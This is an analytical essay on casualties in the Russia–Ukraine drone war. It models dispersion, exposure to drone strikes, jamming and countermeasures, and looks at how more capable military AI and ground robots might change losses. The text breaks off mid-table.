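Biddle's theory covers ground gained as well as losses, and Russia has recently gained little ground for its casualties. Its net gain in the year to mid-July 2026 was 1,114 square miles (about 2,900 square kilometres), according to Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, July 15, 2026* (2026). At McCabe's figure of 30,000 to 34,000 casualties a month, that is about 130 casualties per square kilometre.

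Russian casualties per square kilometre gained then rose sharply. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026) gives 465 casualties for each square kilometre that Russian forces seized in August 2026, or 340 counting ground they had only infiltrated. *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026) reports that Russia lost more ground than it gained in October, despite more than 54,000 casualties by Kyiv's count. *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports that Russian forces seized or consolidated 197 square kilometres that month, but gained less than 20 after losses elsewhere. With 68,104 casualties, that is about 350 per square kilometre seized or consolidated, and over 3,400 per square kilometre of net gain.

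The British and French suffered about 620,000 casualties on the Somme in 1916 to take roughly 300 square kilometres, or about 2,000 per square kilometre. Russian forces in 2026 suffered fewer casualties than that per square kilometre seized, but in November they suffered more per square kilometre of net gain. CSIS (2025) calculated that Russian troops advanced about 50 metres a day in areas such as Kharkiv, compared with 80 on the Somme and 1,580 in Galicia in 1914.

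Losses per square kilometre gained also rise when commanders persist with failed attacks, so a high figure does not prove that weapons have become deadlier. Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps told Rushton that Russian officers are given deadlines for taking places and can then no longer call off an unsuccessful attack. Moscow was also trying to show progress during peace talks.

### Drones or poor manoeuvre?

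Salinas and LeVay (2026) take this explanation further in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* by comparing drones with medieval cavalry. They argue that cavalry dominated Europe because the Roman institutions that had trained disciplined infantry had collapsed. Cavalry lost its advantage when the Swiss trained good infantry again, although neither side had a new weapon. Similarly, they argue, drones thrive in Ukraine because Russia could not coordinate its infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft, failed to win control of the air, and settled into a static war.

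A static front helps drone crews, who need safe places to launch from, working communications and time to set up. Salinas and LeVay expect that a well-led army with strong air support would overrun or bomb the launch sites, and that drones would then be a deadly nuisance rather than a decisive weapon. They point out that two large forces with drones have not yet fought each other on the move, before either could dig in. Their view has changed since 2025, when they presented drones as the forefront of a military revolution.

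Their argument helps to explain the gap between the two sides' losses. Ryan judged in late 2025 that Russia was slightly ahead in frontline drone operations, so the quality of the drones can't explain why Russia apparently suffers several times as many casualties. Russia attacks more often and in worse conditions, which probably explains much of the gap. Ukrainian counterattacks also retook about 155 square miles in the spring of 2026, which suggests that it is still possible to attack across a drone-filled front.

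But drones are also partly why Russian units manoeuvre badly, because they destroy vehicles many kilometres behind the front. McCabe concludes that the war strongly favours the defender and has constrained Ukrainian counterattacks too, although Ukraine has different commanders and a different military culture. Ryan thought Russia had become better at learning and at small-unit tactics by late 2025, yet Russian losses rose over the following year. If poor manoeuvre were the main cause of the losses, better tactics should have reduced them, unless Russia used the improvement to launch more attacks. No army of the kind Salinas and LeVay have in mind has fought a war like this one, so their prediction remains untested.

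### Are more of the wounded dying?

In most earlier wars, about a fifth to a quarter of soldiers hit by weapons died on the battlefield. Several officials now give far higher shares for Russia. Zelensky said in March 2026 that nearly two Russians were dying for each one wounded, according to Gwara Media's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian military casualties is now 8:1*. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* cites Ukrainian commanders who say up to 70% of Russian casualties are deaths.

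Drones could plausibly raise the share of hit soldiers who die. A gunner who wounds a soldier with a shell usually doesn't know it, but a drone pilot can see that the soldier is still moving and send another drone. Helpers who come for him are targets as well, and an ambulance can't drive through the kill zone. Suppose that 100 soldiers are hit and 20 die at once. If second strikes kill 30% of the other 80, and a quarter of those who remain die before anyone can treat them, deaths rise from 20 to 58 (20 + 24 + 14), even though the first strike is no deadlier than before.

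Figures from outside Ukraine point in the same direction. In October 2025, NATO counted over 250,000 dead among 1.1 million Russian casualties, or 23% (Espreso, *The Russian army has exceeded 1.1 million battlefield losses*, 2025). By February 2026, its figures were 350,000 among 1.3 million, or 27% (*NATO reported 1.3 million losses for Russian army in war against Ukraine*). A NATO official admitted being surprised by the proportion of dead (RBC-Ukraine, *NATO assesses Russia’s war casualties*). McCabe's figures give up to 32%. Another NATO official said that up to 28,000 Russians had died in September 2026 (Vivdych, *Ten casualties to one, by a NATO official’s count*, 2026). That would be more than half of Kyiv's count of Russian casualties for the month, which was lower than October's record of about 54,000.

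The leaked death records are stronger evidence because they don't come from Russia's opponents. If only a quarter of casualties had died, 700,000 deaths would imply 2.8 million casualties by September. That is nearly twice Kyiv's count of about 1.54 million, and Kyiv has no obvious reason to understate Russian losses. Using Kyiv's count, 700,000 deaths would mean that 46% of casualties died, and even the 490,000 registered deaths would mean 32%. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) also finds that the share of deaths that Russia registers late has grown dramatically since 2024. This is what one would expect if more bodies could not be recovered, although Russia has also changed its procedure for declaring people dead.

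The size of the increase is much harder to establish. Kyiv's count may leave out many light wounds, which would make the share of casualties who die look too high. Ukrainian drone crews can confirm a death on video more easily than a wound, because a wounded man may crawl out of sight. The series also can't be combined to show a trend. Subtracting NATO's totals for October 2025 from the later Russian and Ukrainian ones would leave about 450,000 deaths among only 440,000 casualties, which is impossible. Either NATO underestimated the earlier deaths or one of the later totals is wrong.

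It seems reasonable to estimate that a third to a half of Russian casualties over the whole war have died, and the share in 2026 may well be higher. The claim of two-thirds or more still rests mainly on Ukrainian statements. McCabe's estimates for Ukraine imply that 24% of its casualties died, which is close to the historical proportion. Ukraine's share could be lower than Russia's because its soldiers more often fight from prepared positions near their own medics, but the low and high ends of the estimate both give exactly 24%, so the figure may only reflect an assumed ratio.

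### Where the old pattern holds

Until the summer of 2026, the daily loss rate of the whole Russian force was no higher than one would expect from the Second World War, even though drones could find and attack single soldiers. The armies had also spread out further, as Dupuy's theory would predict. The loss rate has risen since then, which is a warning sign, but a few months of heavy attacks, measured by one side's count, are too little to establish a new trend.

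High yearly losses with a low daily loss rate also fit the post-1900 pattern. The figures for assault infantry are too poor to show whether their losses fit it.

The drone war differs most clearly from earlier wars in its death rate. At 20,000 to 28,000 deaths a month, 0.10% to 0.13% of the Russian force dies each day. An American army in the Second World War that took casualties at 0.3% a day, about 26% of whom died on the field or later in hospital, had a daily death rate of about 0.08%. A Russian soldier in 2026 has therefore faced a higher daily risk of death than an American soldier on a day of engagement in that war, even in months when the Russian's risk of becoming a casualty was only about half the American's.

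## Does dispersion still protect soldiers who can be found one by one?

Dispersion used to protect soldiers partly because firing artillery at one soldier wasted shells and revealed the gun's position. Drones have largely removed both drawbacks. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, explains that FPV drones are cheap enough for armies to use against individuals who were not previously worth the risk.

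Fried (2025) reports in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* that most drones in Ukraine cost €300 to €5,000 and that Ukrainian troops received 200,000 a month. Russia had roughly 33,000 casualties a month in 2025. If drones caused three-quarters of them, Ukraine received about eight drones, costing €2,400 to €40,000 in total, for each casualty they caused. This figure is rough because many of those drones carried cameras or attacked vehicles.

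A shell that fell at random among a Second World War corps hit 0.006 people on average, and spreading out further would have lowered that number. A drone whose pilot has picked out a soldier hits about one person, however far away the next soldier is. Dispersion can therefore reduce the number of people hit per successful drone strike to one, but no lower. Once soldiers are that spread out, losses depend mostly on how often drones find someone and how long that person stays exposed.

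### A model of exposure

If successful strikes on a group come at random and at a steady average rate, then:

chance of being struck = 1 − e^(−rate × time)

Here e is about 2.718, and the rate is the number of successful strikes per hour. The formula works like the earlier one for a soldier's risk over many days of battle, but divides the days into very short intervals. The numbers below are invented.

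| Group | Strikes per hour | Hours exposed | Average strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed team of 6 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 55% |
| Massed platoon of 30 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 39% |

The platoon attracts ten times as many strikes per hour but is exposed for only a sixteenth as long, so it is more likely to get through without being hit.

The model's most important omission is how many people each strike kills or wounds. When the same 30 soldiers cross as five teams of six, they suffer four strikes on average, so they lose eight people if each strike hits two. When they cross as one platoon, they suffer half a strike on average, so they would lose more than eight only if each strike hit more than 16 people. A small FPV drone would rarely hit that many, but a heavy bomb or a cluster shell might.

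The assumed rates matter just as much. An enemy who spots a platoon will probably send every drone available. At eight strikes an hour, the platoon's chance of being struck rises to 86%, with two strikes on average. The supply of drones also limits the number of strikes. Watling watched Ukrainian pilots who could see far more targets than they could hit, and pilots with only three drones ready cannot make four strikes on the five teams.

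Soldiers can also greatly lower the strike rate by keeping still. Re: Russia's *The Zone of Absolute Death* (2026) cites a Russian military channel reporting that troops in some sectors need up to three days to cover the 15 to 17 kilometres to the front. At 0.2 strikes an hour, almost nobody would arrive. To have even a 50% chance of arriving, they would need an average rate below one strike in 100 hours, so they must spend most of the journey well hidden.

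The Irish Defence Forces' magazine, An Cosantóir (2026), teaches much the same idea under the name "timed exposure", in which a clock starts whenever a soldier moves. It advises soldiers who see a drone to freeze or move slowly into concealment, because pilots notice movement most easily and small drones stay overhead for less than 30 minutes. It still calls dispersion essential and recommends moving in groups of two or three where drones are most numerous.

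### Ruzic's dispersion paradox

Branko Ruzic, a defence analyst, suspects that dispersion may already do more harm than good in some real battles. His article *The Dispersion Paradox* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how Russian forces adapted in 2024 and 2025. They cut their assault groups from platoons to four to six soldiers, dug "spider holes" to hide in, and moved almost entirely at night, in bounds of 200 to 400 metres. They also issued thermal camouflage to squads and used extensive jamming. Yet by Ukraine's count, about 1,200 Russian soldiers a day were still being killed or wounded in late December 2025.

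Ruzic argues that a massed company is easy to see but gives the enemy only 10 to 20 minutes to find it, decide and fire. A six-man team creeping through rubble might appear a dozen times in two hours, each time too briefly for a human pilot to attack. Software could combine those glimpses, predict the route and send a drone to wait for the team.

Dispersion also leaves soldiers less able to defend themselves against drones. A company can shoot at drones, jam them and bring air defences, but a team of six soldiers 400 metres from their nearest comrades can do little. Near Borova in July 2025, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions using only air and ground drones. The isolated defenders held up cardboard signs to surrender to the drones.

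Ruzic admits that the data can't prove his hypothesis. He has no casualty figures broken down by formation size. Losses could have stayed high because Ukraine had more drones, Russia attacked more aggressively, the season offered less concealment, or the quality of Russian troops had declined.

An army that suffers high losses after dispersing might have lost even more if it had stayed together, so those losses do not show that dispersion failed. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025) reports that Ukrainian drones had made large mechanised attacks and dense infantry assaults ineffective by late 2024. The drones often broke up such attacks before the Russians reached the front.

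Ruzic's mechanism also depends on software that may not have worked well enough in 2025. He says autonomous drones hit 80–90% of the time, compared with 20–50% for manually controlled ones. But an experienced Ukrainian drone commander told Watling that automatic lock-on made drones much less effective against most targets, and that pilots never used it if they could keep their video feed. Fried also thought claims of full autonomy were exaggerated. Human pilots who share their video can follow a team from one sighting to the next, but that takes many people.

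The evidence is stronger for his point about exposure time. After the large attacks failed, Russia tried small assaults on motorcycles, golf carts and buggies. According to a Ukrainian military observer cited by the Institute for the Study of War, these assaults crossed the kill zone quickly and with fewer casualties, until new Ukrainian drones made them difficult too. Because the groups were small, their success is evidence for moving fast but not for bunching up.

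### Two exercises in the Mojave Desert

The US Army's 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy for visiting brigades at the National Training Center in California, has tried dispersing against drones in exercises. Its commander, Kevin Black, and two of its officers, Tarik Fulcher and Joshua Ratta, described two of these exercises in 2026 for West Point's Modern War Institute.

In one, the regiment faced an armoured brigade that had combined its electronic warfare platoon with a new drone platoon. In the other, it faced a brigade with improved reconnaissance and strike equipment. The regiment prepared for both by spreading its infantry battalions more widely than usual, even though this left gaps in its defence.

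The armoured brigade's drones harassed the regiment's mortar crews for days. The regiment's own drone squadron laid minefields from the air and attacked bridging equipment during a river-crossing exercise. The squadron also took over the brigade's drone signals and attacked its pilots' control stations.

The two exercises produced the highest total losses on both sides in over two and a half years. Reconnaissance drones found vehicles and reported their positions, and strike drones were then likely to destroy them however far apart they were. Scattered platoons could not concentrate enough fire to stop an attack, so the regiment had to counterattack repeatedly. Each battalion had only two or three handheld jammers and shoulder-fired missile launchers, too few to protect so many separate groups. Some platoons had to rely on camouflage, rifles and shotguns.

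Black, Fulcher and Ratta concluded that dispersion was still useful but was probably past its peak value as protection. That is plausible, but the fights were simulated, and soldiers take more risks when they are in no real danger. The officers themselves thought that both sides had used their new weapons to attack more often, which could by itself explain much of the rise in losses. They also had no undispersed regiment for comparison, and vehicles in a desert are easier to find than a soldier in a wood. Their point about jammers is stronger, because a force that splits into three times as many groups needs about three times as many jammers to cover them.

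### Jamming and the ways around it

Most FPV pilots steer by radio, so a jammer that drowns out the signal can make the drone useless. Oleksandr Prokudin, the governor of Ukraine's Kherson region, said electronic systems were stopping about 80% of drone attacks by May 2025, according to DroneXL (2026). He later put the share of drones intercepted at 95%. If both figures are right and measure the same thing, the share that got through fell by three-quarters, from 20% to 5%.

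Russia got around jamming by steering drones through a fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind the drone and carries video and commands without a radio signal. The Institute for the Study of War dates the first of these drones to early 2024. Russian forces used a few in the Kursk region later that year and began using them intensively against Ukrainian supply roads in late April 2025. By mid-July, Ukrainian officials had restricted civilian traffic on a highway that was in places 40 to 50 kilometres from the front. Russia took a little over a year to turn these drones into a serious threat to supplies.

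Ukraine improved its drones' radios instead. By March 2026, according to Re: Russia, Ukrainian drones were using frequencies above 7 gigahertz and hopping between frequencies to avoid interference. Russian military bloggers complained that Russian jammers had no effect on these drones. Unmanned Airspace reported that RUSI, a British defence institute, had earlier called Russia's counter-drone defences the most formidable on earth.

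Fried estimates that drones need software updates every four to six weeks to keep up with jamming. Re: Russia reports that Ukraine now updates its technology every six weeks, down from every six months. The attacker's engineers are adapting just as fast, so this pace does not mean that soldiers are safer.

Jamming also hinders the side that uses it. Watling found that Ukrainian assault units jam heavily while they attack, which interferes with their own drones, so they depend more on unguided artillery during that phase.

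### Nets, dugouts and tunnels

A net can stop a drone whether its pilot uses radio or a cable. Ukraine has protected more than 2,200 kilometres of front-line roads against drones since April 2025, according to a Ministry of Defence figure in UNN's *На прифронтовых дорогах Украины обустроили более 2200 км антидроновой защиты* (2026). Mukhina reports in *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard* (2026) that Kyiv has made protecting such routes a national priority until 2028.

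The length of road covered with nets measures effort rather than lives saved. Nets over roads help drivers more than infantry who have to cross open fields on foot. Ukrainian engineers are also working on a more portable defence, a box that fires nets at approaching FPV drones. *Fishing for drones* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that ten of these boxes were in combat trials in November, so it is too early to judge them.

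Solid cover works well against small warheads. In Euromaidan Press' *Storm a treeline?* (2026), a Ukrainian drone battalion commander said ten FPV strikes might achieve nothing against very strong cover, and one flight by a heavy bomber drone would do more than all ten. FPV drones carry 1.5 to 5 kilograms of explosive, while a heavy bomber carries tens of kilograms. War on the Rocks describes drones that enter dugouts and cellars to hunt for enemy pilots.

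Tunnels can also hide soldiers on the move. The Insider's *Ukraine’s Khartiia Brigade says underground operation pushed 15 kilometers behind Russian lines* (2026) describes an attack near Kupiansk in which the brigade says it killed about 100 Russians and captured 30. The brigade's soldiers spent weeks in a disused gas pipeline, according to CBS News' *Ukrainian troops say they battled through underground gas pipeline to launch attack* (2026). Euronews' *Inside Ukraine's extraordinary underground pipeline operation against Russian forces near Kupiansk* (2026) notes that Russian troops had used the tactic first.

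The operation suggests that soldiers can still surprise an enemy who constantly watches the surface. But the casualty figures come from the brigade itself, few places have a suitable pipeline, and an enemy who knows about one can block or watch it.

### Bad weather and decoys

Fog and rain keep many drones from flying and blind others. A senior Ukrainian officer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said that 30 to 40 Russians could infiltrate Pokrovsk in such weather, compared with at most ten in good weather. These figures don't show what share of the soldiers survived, but they are some of the best evidence that detection limits what infantry can do. Ukrainian troops also used snow and fog as cover for advances in early 2026.

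Attackers cannot control when fog comes, though, and it does not stop artillery from shelling positions that gunners have already mapped. Some fixed-wing drones also handle bad weather better than small drones with rotors. Darkness protects soldiers less than it once did because thermal cameras are cheap. Russian infiltrators carry thermal sheeting to hide from these cameras and hold it away from their bodies so that it does not warm up.

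The evidence for decoys and other deception is mostly anecdotal. An Cosantóir mentions soldiers who play dead, and veterans who noticed that well-equipped troops drew fire when conscripts did not. It advises soldiers to become the least interesting target. But if pilots have a fixed number of drones and plenty of targets, a soldier who looks uninteresting may only shift the danger to someone else. A dummy is more useful because it uses up a drone.

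### Shooting down drones and hunting their crews

Interception rates are highest for the long-range drones that attack cities and power stations. UNN's *Украина перехватывает до 99% российских ударных дронов, но враг готовит новую угрозу* (2026) reports that Ukraine intercepts 95–99% of the conventional type, and that Russia plans to make up to 3,000 faster, jet-powered drones a month. The jets are already harder to stop. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77% of the jets and neutralised 91% of the other drones. About 255 of the roughly 325 drones that got through were jets.

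Infantry are harder to protect in this way because FPV drones are small, numerous and launched from nearby. According to Ukrainian totals reported by JLW Newsletter, Ukraine's drones shot down 32,000 Russian drones and made 240,000 hits on personnel in 2025. This suggests that shooting down other drones was still a small part of what Ukraine's drones did that year. It does not give an interception rate, which also depends on how many drones Russia launched.

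Attacking drone pilots can protect many soldiers at once. From the spring of 2025, Russia's specialist drone organisation, Rubikon, made Ukrainian drone crews a priority target. Casualties among the crews reportedly rose, and survivors had to work deeper underground and move more often. Watling says such attacks have forced pilots further back and shortened their reach, so most FPV kills happen within three kilometres of Ukraine's forward positions.

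This campaign helped Russian infantry get into Pokrovsk in October 2025. *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) concludes that Russia narrowed the gap in drone capability that year but did not break through decisively. By March 2026, Ukraine had regained the advantage with its new radios and attacks deeper behind the Russian front. Russian forces had also lost access to Starlink satellite internet, a loss that a Ukrainian general said made their drones 20–40% less effective.

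### One layer among several

These measures can be combined, because the strike rate in the exposure model is itself a product:

rate = sightings per hour × chance that a drone attacks × chance that it gets through × chance that it hits

Suppose camouflage halves the number of sightings, attacks on crews halve the chance that a drone is available, and jamming halves the chance that it gets through. Strikes on the team fall from 0.2 an hour to 0.025, and its risk of being struck over four hours falls from 55% to about 10%. If the enemy switches to fibre-optic drones and the jamming stops working, the risk rises to 18%, still far below 55%. Real measures are not fully independent, since jamming can also disable friendly interceptors.

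Watling describes Ukrainian units that combine measures like these over operations of five to ten days. They first attack the enemy's reconnaissance drones, guns and drone crews, and lay mines on supply routes. The infantry then attack under heavy jamming, ideally in bad weather or when thermal cameras show people and the ground at similar temperatures. Tanks support the infantry and draw fire away from them. A suitably modified tank can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage.

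Ukrainian officers estimate that attackers lose about 5% of their force in successful attacks of this kind on favourable terrain, and 10% on unfavourable terrain. They put losses at up to 50% in unsuccessful attacks without these methods. Comparing successes with failures exaggerates the methods' benefit, and the figures come from only two commanders.

Robots can keep soldiers out of some dangerous places. Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, including supply runs and evacuations, according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). The Australian Army Research Centre says half of casualties occur behind the front lines. If robots halved soldiers' exposure there, total casualties might fall by about a quarter.

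Dispersion still protects soldiers, but no longer well enough on its own. Soldiers who bunched together would still be easy targets for artillery and heavy bombs, and neither side has found a way to return to massed attacks. The Hoover Institution estimates that only 10 to 30 infantry are on the line in a typical square kilometre of active front. Once soldiers are in twos and threes, moving them further apart gives little extra protection against a pilot who can see them.

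Dispersion also makes ground harder to hold or take. The Institute for the Study of War found that Ukraine's dispersal under drone attack left gaps that Russian infantry used to infiltrate Pokrovsk. But Russia's small groups have had trouble exploiting such gaps, and *Update from the Battlefield* (Kofman and Evans, 2026) judged in April that infiltration had failed to produce meaningful gains.

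## What would more capable military AI change?

How often drones strike a team of soldiers depends on how often they find the team and on the chances that a drone is free to attack, gets through and hits. More capable AI could raise all four. At 0.2 strikes an hour, the dispersed team in the exposure model has a 55% chance of being struck in four hours. If AI doubles both how often drones find the team and the chance that one is free to attack, the rate rises to 0.8 an hour and the chance of a strike to 96%. If AI also guides interceptors that stop three-quarters of those drones, the chance drops back to 55%.

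AI won't necessarily favour the attacker. Much depends on how it affects four things that used to protect soldiers. Soldiers could hide, the enemy had too few people to attack everyone it saw, armies had time to adapt, and fear slowed human attackers.

### What armies use in late 2026

In April 2026, Ukraine's former defence minister, Andriy Zagorodnyuk, judged in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that fully autonomous weapons were still immature and often did worse in battle than people expected. *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu's mid-2026 report for the Hudson Institute, similarly finds that AI mostly helps drones navigate, recognise and lock on to a target, and fly the last part of an attack, while a human usually flies or supervises. One exception is Russia's V2U drone, which appears to pick its own targets with a small onboard computer.

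| Use of AI | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Combining data from many sensors on one map | Daily use |
| Suggesting targets to staff officers | Large-scale use in the Iran war |
| Lock-on and guidance in the final approach | Common, with uneven results |
| Drones that choose their own targets | Limited use |
| A few drones that coordinate an attack | Limited use |
| Ground robots that drive a mapped route unsteered | New |
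| Large swarms that search, share out targets and attack with little supervision | Forecast |

The entry for small groups is based on Ukrainian units that had used software from a company called Swarmer by 2025. They typically used it with about three drones at a time, far fewer than the swarms of hundreds that many forecasts assume.

### Hiding from many sensors

Software that searches video for soldiers misses some of them and wrongly flags other objects. Suppose a drone films 10,000 warm or moving objects, of which 20 are soldiers. If the software detects 95% of the soldiers and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects, it finds 19 soldiers and raises about 100 false alarms. A crew that sent an attack drone to every alert would waste more than four in five of those drones.

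If the software also uses a different kind of sensor with the same error rates, and counts only what both detect, it finds 18 soldiers and raises about one false alarm, assuming the sensors' errors are independent. Combining sensors could therefore matter more than improving any one of them.

Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites, microphones, radio intercepts and soldiers. Zagorodnyuk says this can cut the time between sighting a target and striking it to minutes, sometimes seconds. In Hedgehog 2025, a NATO exercise in Estonia, about ten Ukrainians used Delta against an attacking mechanised force of several thousand. Kasapoğlu cites accounts that they notionally destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 other strikes in roughly half a day. But the mechanised force moved as if nobody could see it, so the exercise is weak evidence of how troops who know how to hide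 would fare.

Some targets are also much easier to find than others. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, US Army colonel Davis (2025) calls a tank "loud" because it stands out to nearly every sensor, and a single phone in a city "quiet". Davis doubts that battlefields will ever become fully transparent. AI will probably threaten vehicles, guns and headquarters well before it threatens a motionless soldier in a cellar.

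Forces trying to hide can adapt too. Sensor errors aren't really independent, since fog and thick cover can defeat several sensors at once. Decoys still work, but an inflatable tank now has to give off heat and radio signals and sit on churned-up ground. Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, which Kasapoğlu says makes them harder for software trained on older pictures to recognise. Ukraine responds by retraining the software on new footage. An army could also run recognition software on its own positions and cover up whatever the software detects.

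### Too few pilots

A pilot usually flies one drone at a time, and Ukrainian crews have often seen far more targets than they could attack. Terminal guidance, in which the drone steers itself toward a target the pilot has marked, helps mainly when a jammer cuts the signal near the end of the flight. It saves the pilot little time, because somebody still has to find the target and fly the drone to it.

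Automatic search and target selection would save much more. If one pilot could supervise five drones, the same crews could make five times as many attacks, until they ran short of drones, batteries or people to load them. The need for people is a real limit. Davis cites Watling's finding that automation does not make armies smaller, because drones need people to arm, repair and update them.

Electric power is another limit. Davis estimates that a powerful data-centre chip and a spare battery would add only about 1.5 kilograms to a drone, but that the drone could run the chip for only about ten seconds. Most drones therefore leave heavy analysis to a computer on the ground, so they need a working link to it. Smaller chips like the V2U's use less power but can't run such large models. This limit will probably ease as chips and batteries improve.

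Defenders have the same shortage of attention, and AI could help them at least as much. Steering an interceptor by hand into a small, fast drone is hard. Kasapoğlu explains that companies such as Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting interceptor, need thousands of labelled pictures from many angles to teach a drone to recognise its target. Davis reports that AI also aims small-calibre guns at drones, and that these guns can operate closer to the front than older fixed systems could.

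An interceptor's price matters as much as its accuracy. The US Navy has fired interceptors that cost more than $15 million each in operations against Houthi forces, whose drones cost $2,000 to $20,000. One of those interceptors costs more than 750 drones. AI will help defenders most if it makes cheap interceptors accurate.

### Learning in weeks

The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization thought armies needed about 20 years to build tactics around a new weapon. Zagorodnyuk describes Ukrainian units that modify their drones in workshops near the front and sometimes use a change within days. Davis says each side in Ukraine has often adapted to the other's innovations in under 12 weeks.

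Faster learning doesn't protect soldiers if the enemy speeds up equally. As a rough guide:

share of time without an answer = weeks to find an answer ÷ weeks between new threats

If a new kind of guidance appears every 12 weeks and the defenders need six weeks to counter it, they are exposed half the time. If AI makes both sides three times as fast, a new kind appears every four weeks and takes two weeks to counter, so the defenders are still exposed half the time. But if only the attackers speed up, a new kind appears every four weeks and still takes six weeks to counter, so the defenders are always exposed.

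Attackers could well adapt faster than defenders. An attacker can send new software to thousands of drones in a day, but a defender may have to manufacture new jammers and teach several hundred thousand soldiers to use them, which would take longer. A defence made up mostly of software-guided interceptors would be less affected.

Production limits also slow attackers. Kasapoğlu puts China's share of the global drone market at 80–90%, and the Carnegie Endowment warned in August 2026 that mass production of autonomous drones would require substitutes for Chinese parts that don't exist yet. Armies would also have to redesign their doctrine, training and supply, and a major war might be over before they finished.

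Peacetime armies may learn more from other countries' wars than they used to. In early 2026 Ukraine decided to let its partners train AI models on its combat data. Thousands of hours of labelled video should be harder to misread than the impressions European observers brought home from the Russo-Japanese War, but the video shows only the kind of war Ukraine is fighting.

### Machines without fear

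Machine guns stopped many attacks without hitting most of the attackers, because those who weren't hit lay down. A robot keeps going until something disables it or cuts its link. It doesn't need to rest, and it won't retreat after losing a tenth of its group unless somebody orders it to.

Shawn Woodford of The Dupuy Institute used this point to support an argument by Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military AI. Scharre was answering an article that claimed the technology behind swarms would also let ordinary anti-aircraft guns shoot them down cheaply. He agreed that drones were vulnerable to such guns, but thought swarms could still bring back mass, meaning large numbers of fighters or heavy fire. He also argued that the American habit of relying on better technology rather than numbers was becoming too expensive.

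Robots' lack of fear may not be enough to bring back massed forces. Soldiers spread out partly from fear, as Dupuy thought, but also because one shell could hit many of them. One shell can destroy many robots too. A commander can accept that loss if the robots are cheap, but may still prefer to space them out. Human defenders may also run or surrender sooner when they face a mass of machines they can't frighten.

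Davis offers a firmer economic reason to expect large numbers of drones. For the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, an army can buy more than 130 FPV drones, which have over four times the Javelin's range. If one in ten works, that gives 13 hits. But he thinks massed human forces have become more vulnerable. In his account, troops must stay dispersed wherever enemy drones can reach them, suppress those drones, concentrate briefly to take an objective and then scatter again. His view is compatible with Woodford's if the massed forces are mostly machines.

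### When drones arrive all at once

Davis bases part of his argument on a model by Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who studied missile battles between ships. Lanchester's laws treat fire as a steady stream. Missiles and drones often come in salvos, and the defenders can shoot some of them down. For *A* attackers and *B* defenders, Hughes's model is:

defenders lost = (*s* × *A* − *d* × *B*) ÷ *h*

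Here *s* is the number of well-aimed shots each attacker sends, *d* is the number each defender can stop, and *h* is the number of hits it takes to destroy one defender. Losses cannot be less than zero or more than *B*.

Suppose ten armoured vehicles can each stop three drones, and it takes two hits to destroy one vehicle.

| Drones that would hit | Stopped | Hits | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
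| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 50, if each vehicle can stop five | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the salvo model, an attack two-thirds larger can take the defenders from no losses to total destruction. Under Lanchester's law for aimed fire, two-thirds more shooters would at first cause only two-thirds more losses. If drone warfare resembles the salvo model, a modest improvement in AI on either side could change losses abruptly, and a century of slowly falling loss rates would be of little use in predicting the change.

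The model also helps to show that dispersion protects forces only while they are hard to find, and AI search could make them easier to find. Hughes found that a weaker but dispersed fleet that struck first could destroy a stronger one built around a few large ships. A single salvo can't sink ships the enemy hasn't found. But once found, dispersed vehicles may be too far apart to protect one another. In the example, an attacker needs 32 drones to destroy the first vehicle in the group, but only five to destroy a vehicle on its own.

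Real attacks are messier than the example: drones arrive at different times, several may hit the same wreck, and defenders run out of ammunition. The example shows how sharp the threshold can be, but armies don't know where it lies until they fight.

### Robots at the front

The simplest way to protect soldiers is to send robots in their place. Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, more than three times as many as in January, according to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* from the government-run outlet UNITED24 Media. The outlet's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* reports that Ukraine ordered over 22,000 robots in the first seven months of the year. Ukraine's General Staff says the robots can reduce casualties by up to 30%, though it is unclear how it measured this.

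People still steer most of these vehicles. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a newer type that can drive almost 20 kilometres by itself, which frees its crew to watch for mines and drones. It needs a route that soldiers have already scanned, so it suits supply runs better than attacks across unfamiliar ground.

Robots have also begun to fight. Kasapoğlu reports that in April 2026 Ukrainian forces took a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, with no infantry exposed. A larger attack near Lyman that autumn apparently failed. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* cites Russian accounts of 28 robots, 18 with anti-tank weapons, two with grenade launchers and eight meant to blow themselves up. The Russians said they repelled the attack. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed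 robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) credits Russian drones with the defence but expects Ukraine to keep trying, since it is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

The attack near Lyman illustrates how destruction could rise while human losses fall. An infantry assault that failed the same way might have killed dozens of people. The arithmetic below uses invented numbers for a day at the front.

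| | Soldiers exposed | Daily risk | Soldiers hit | Robots destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers only | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0 |
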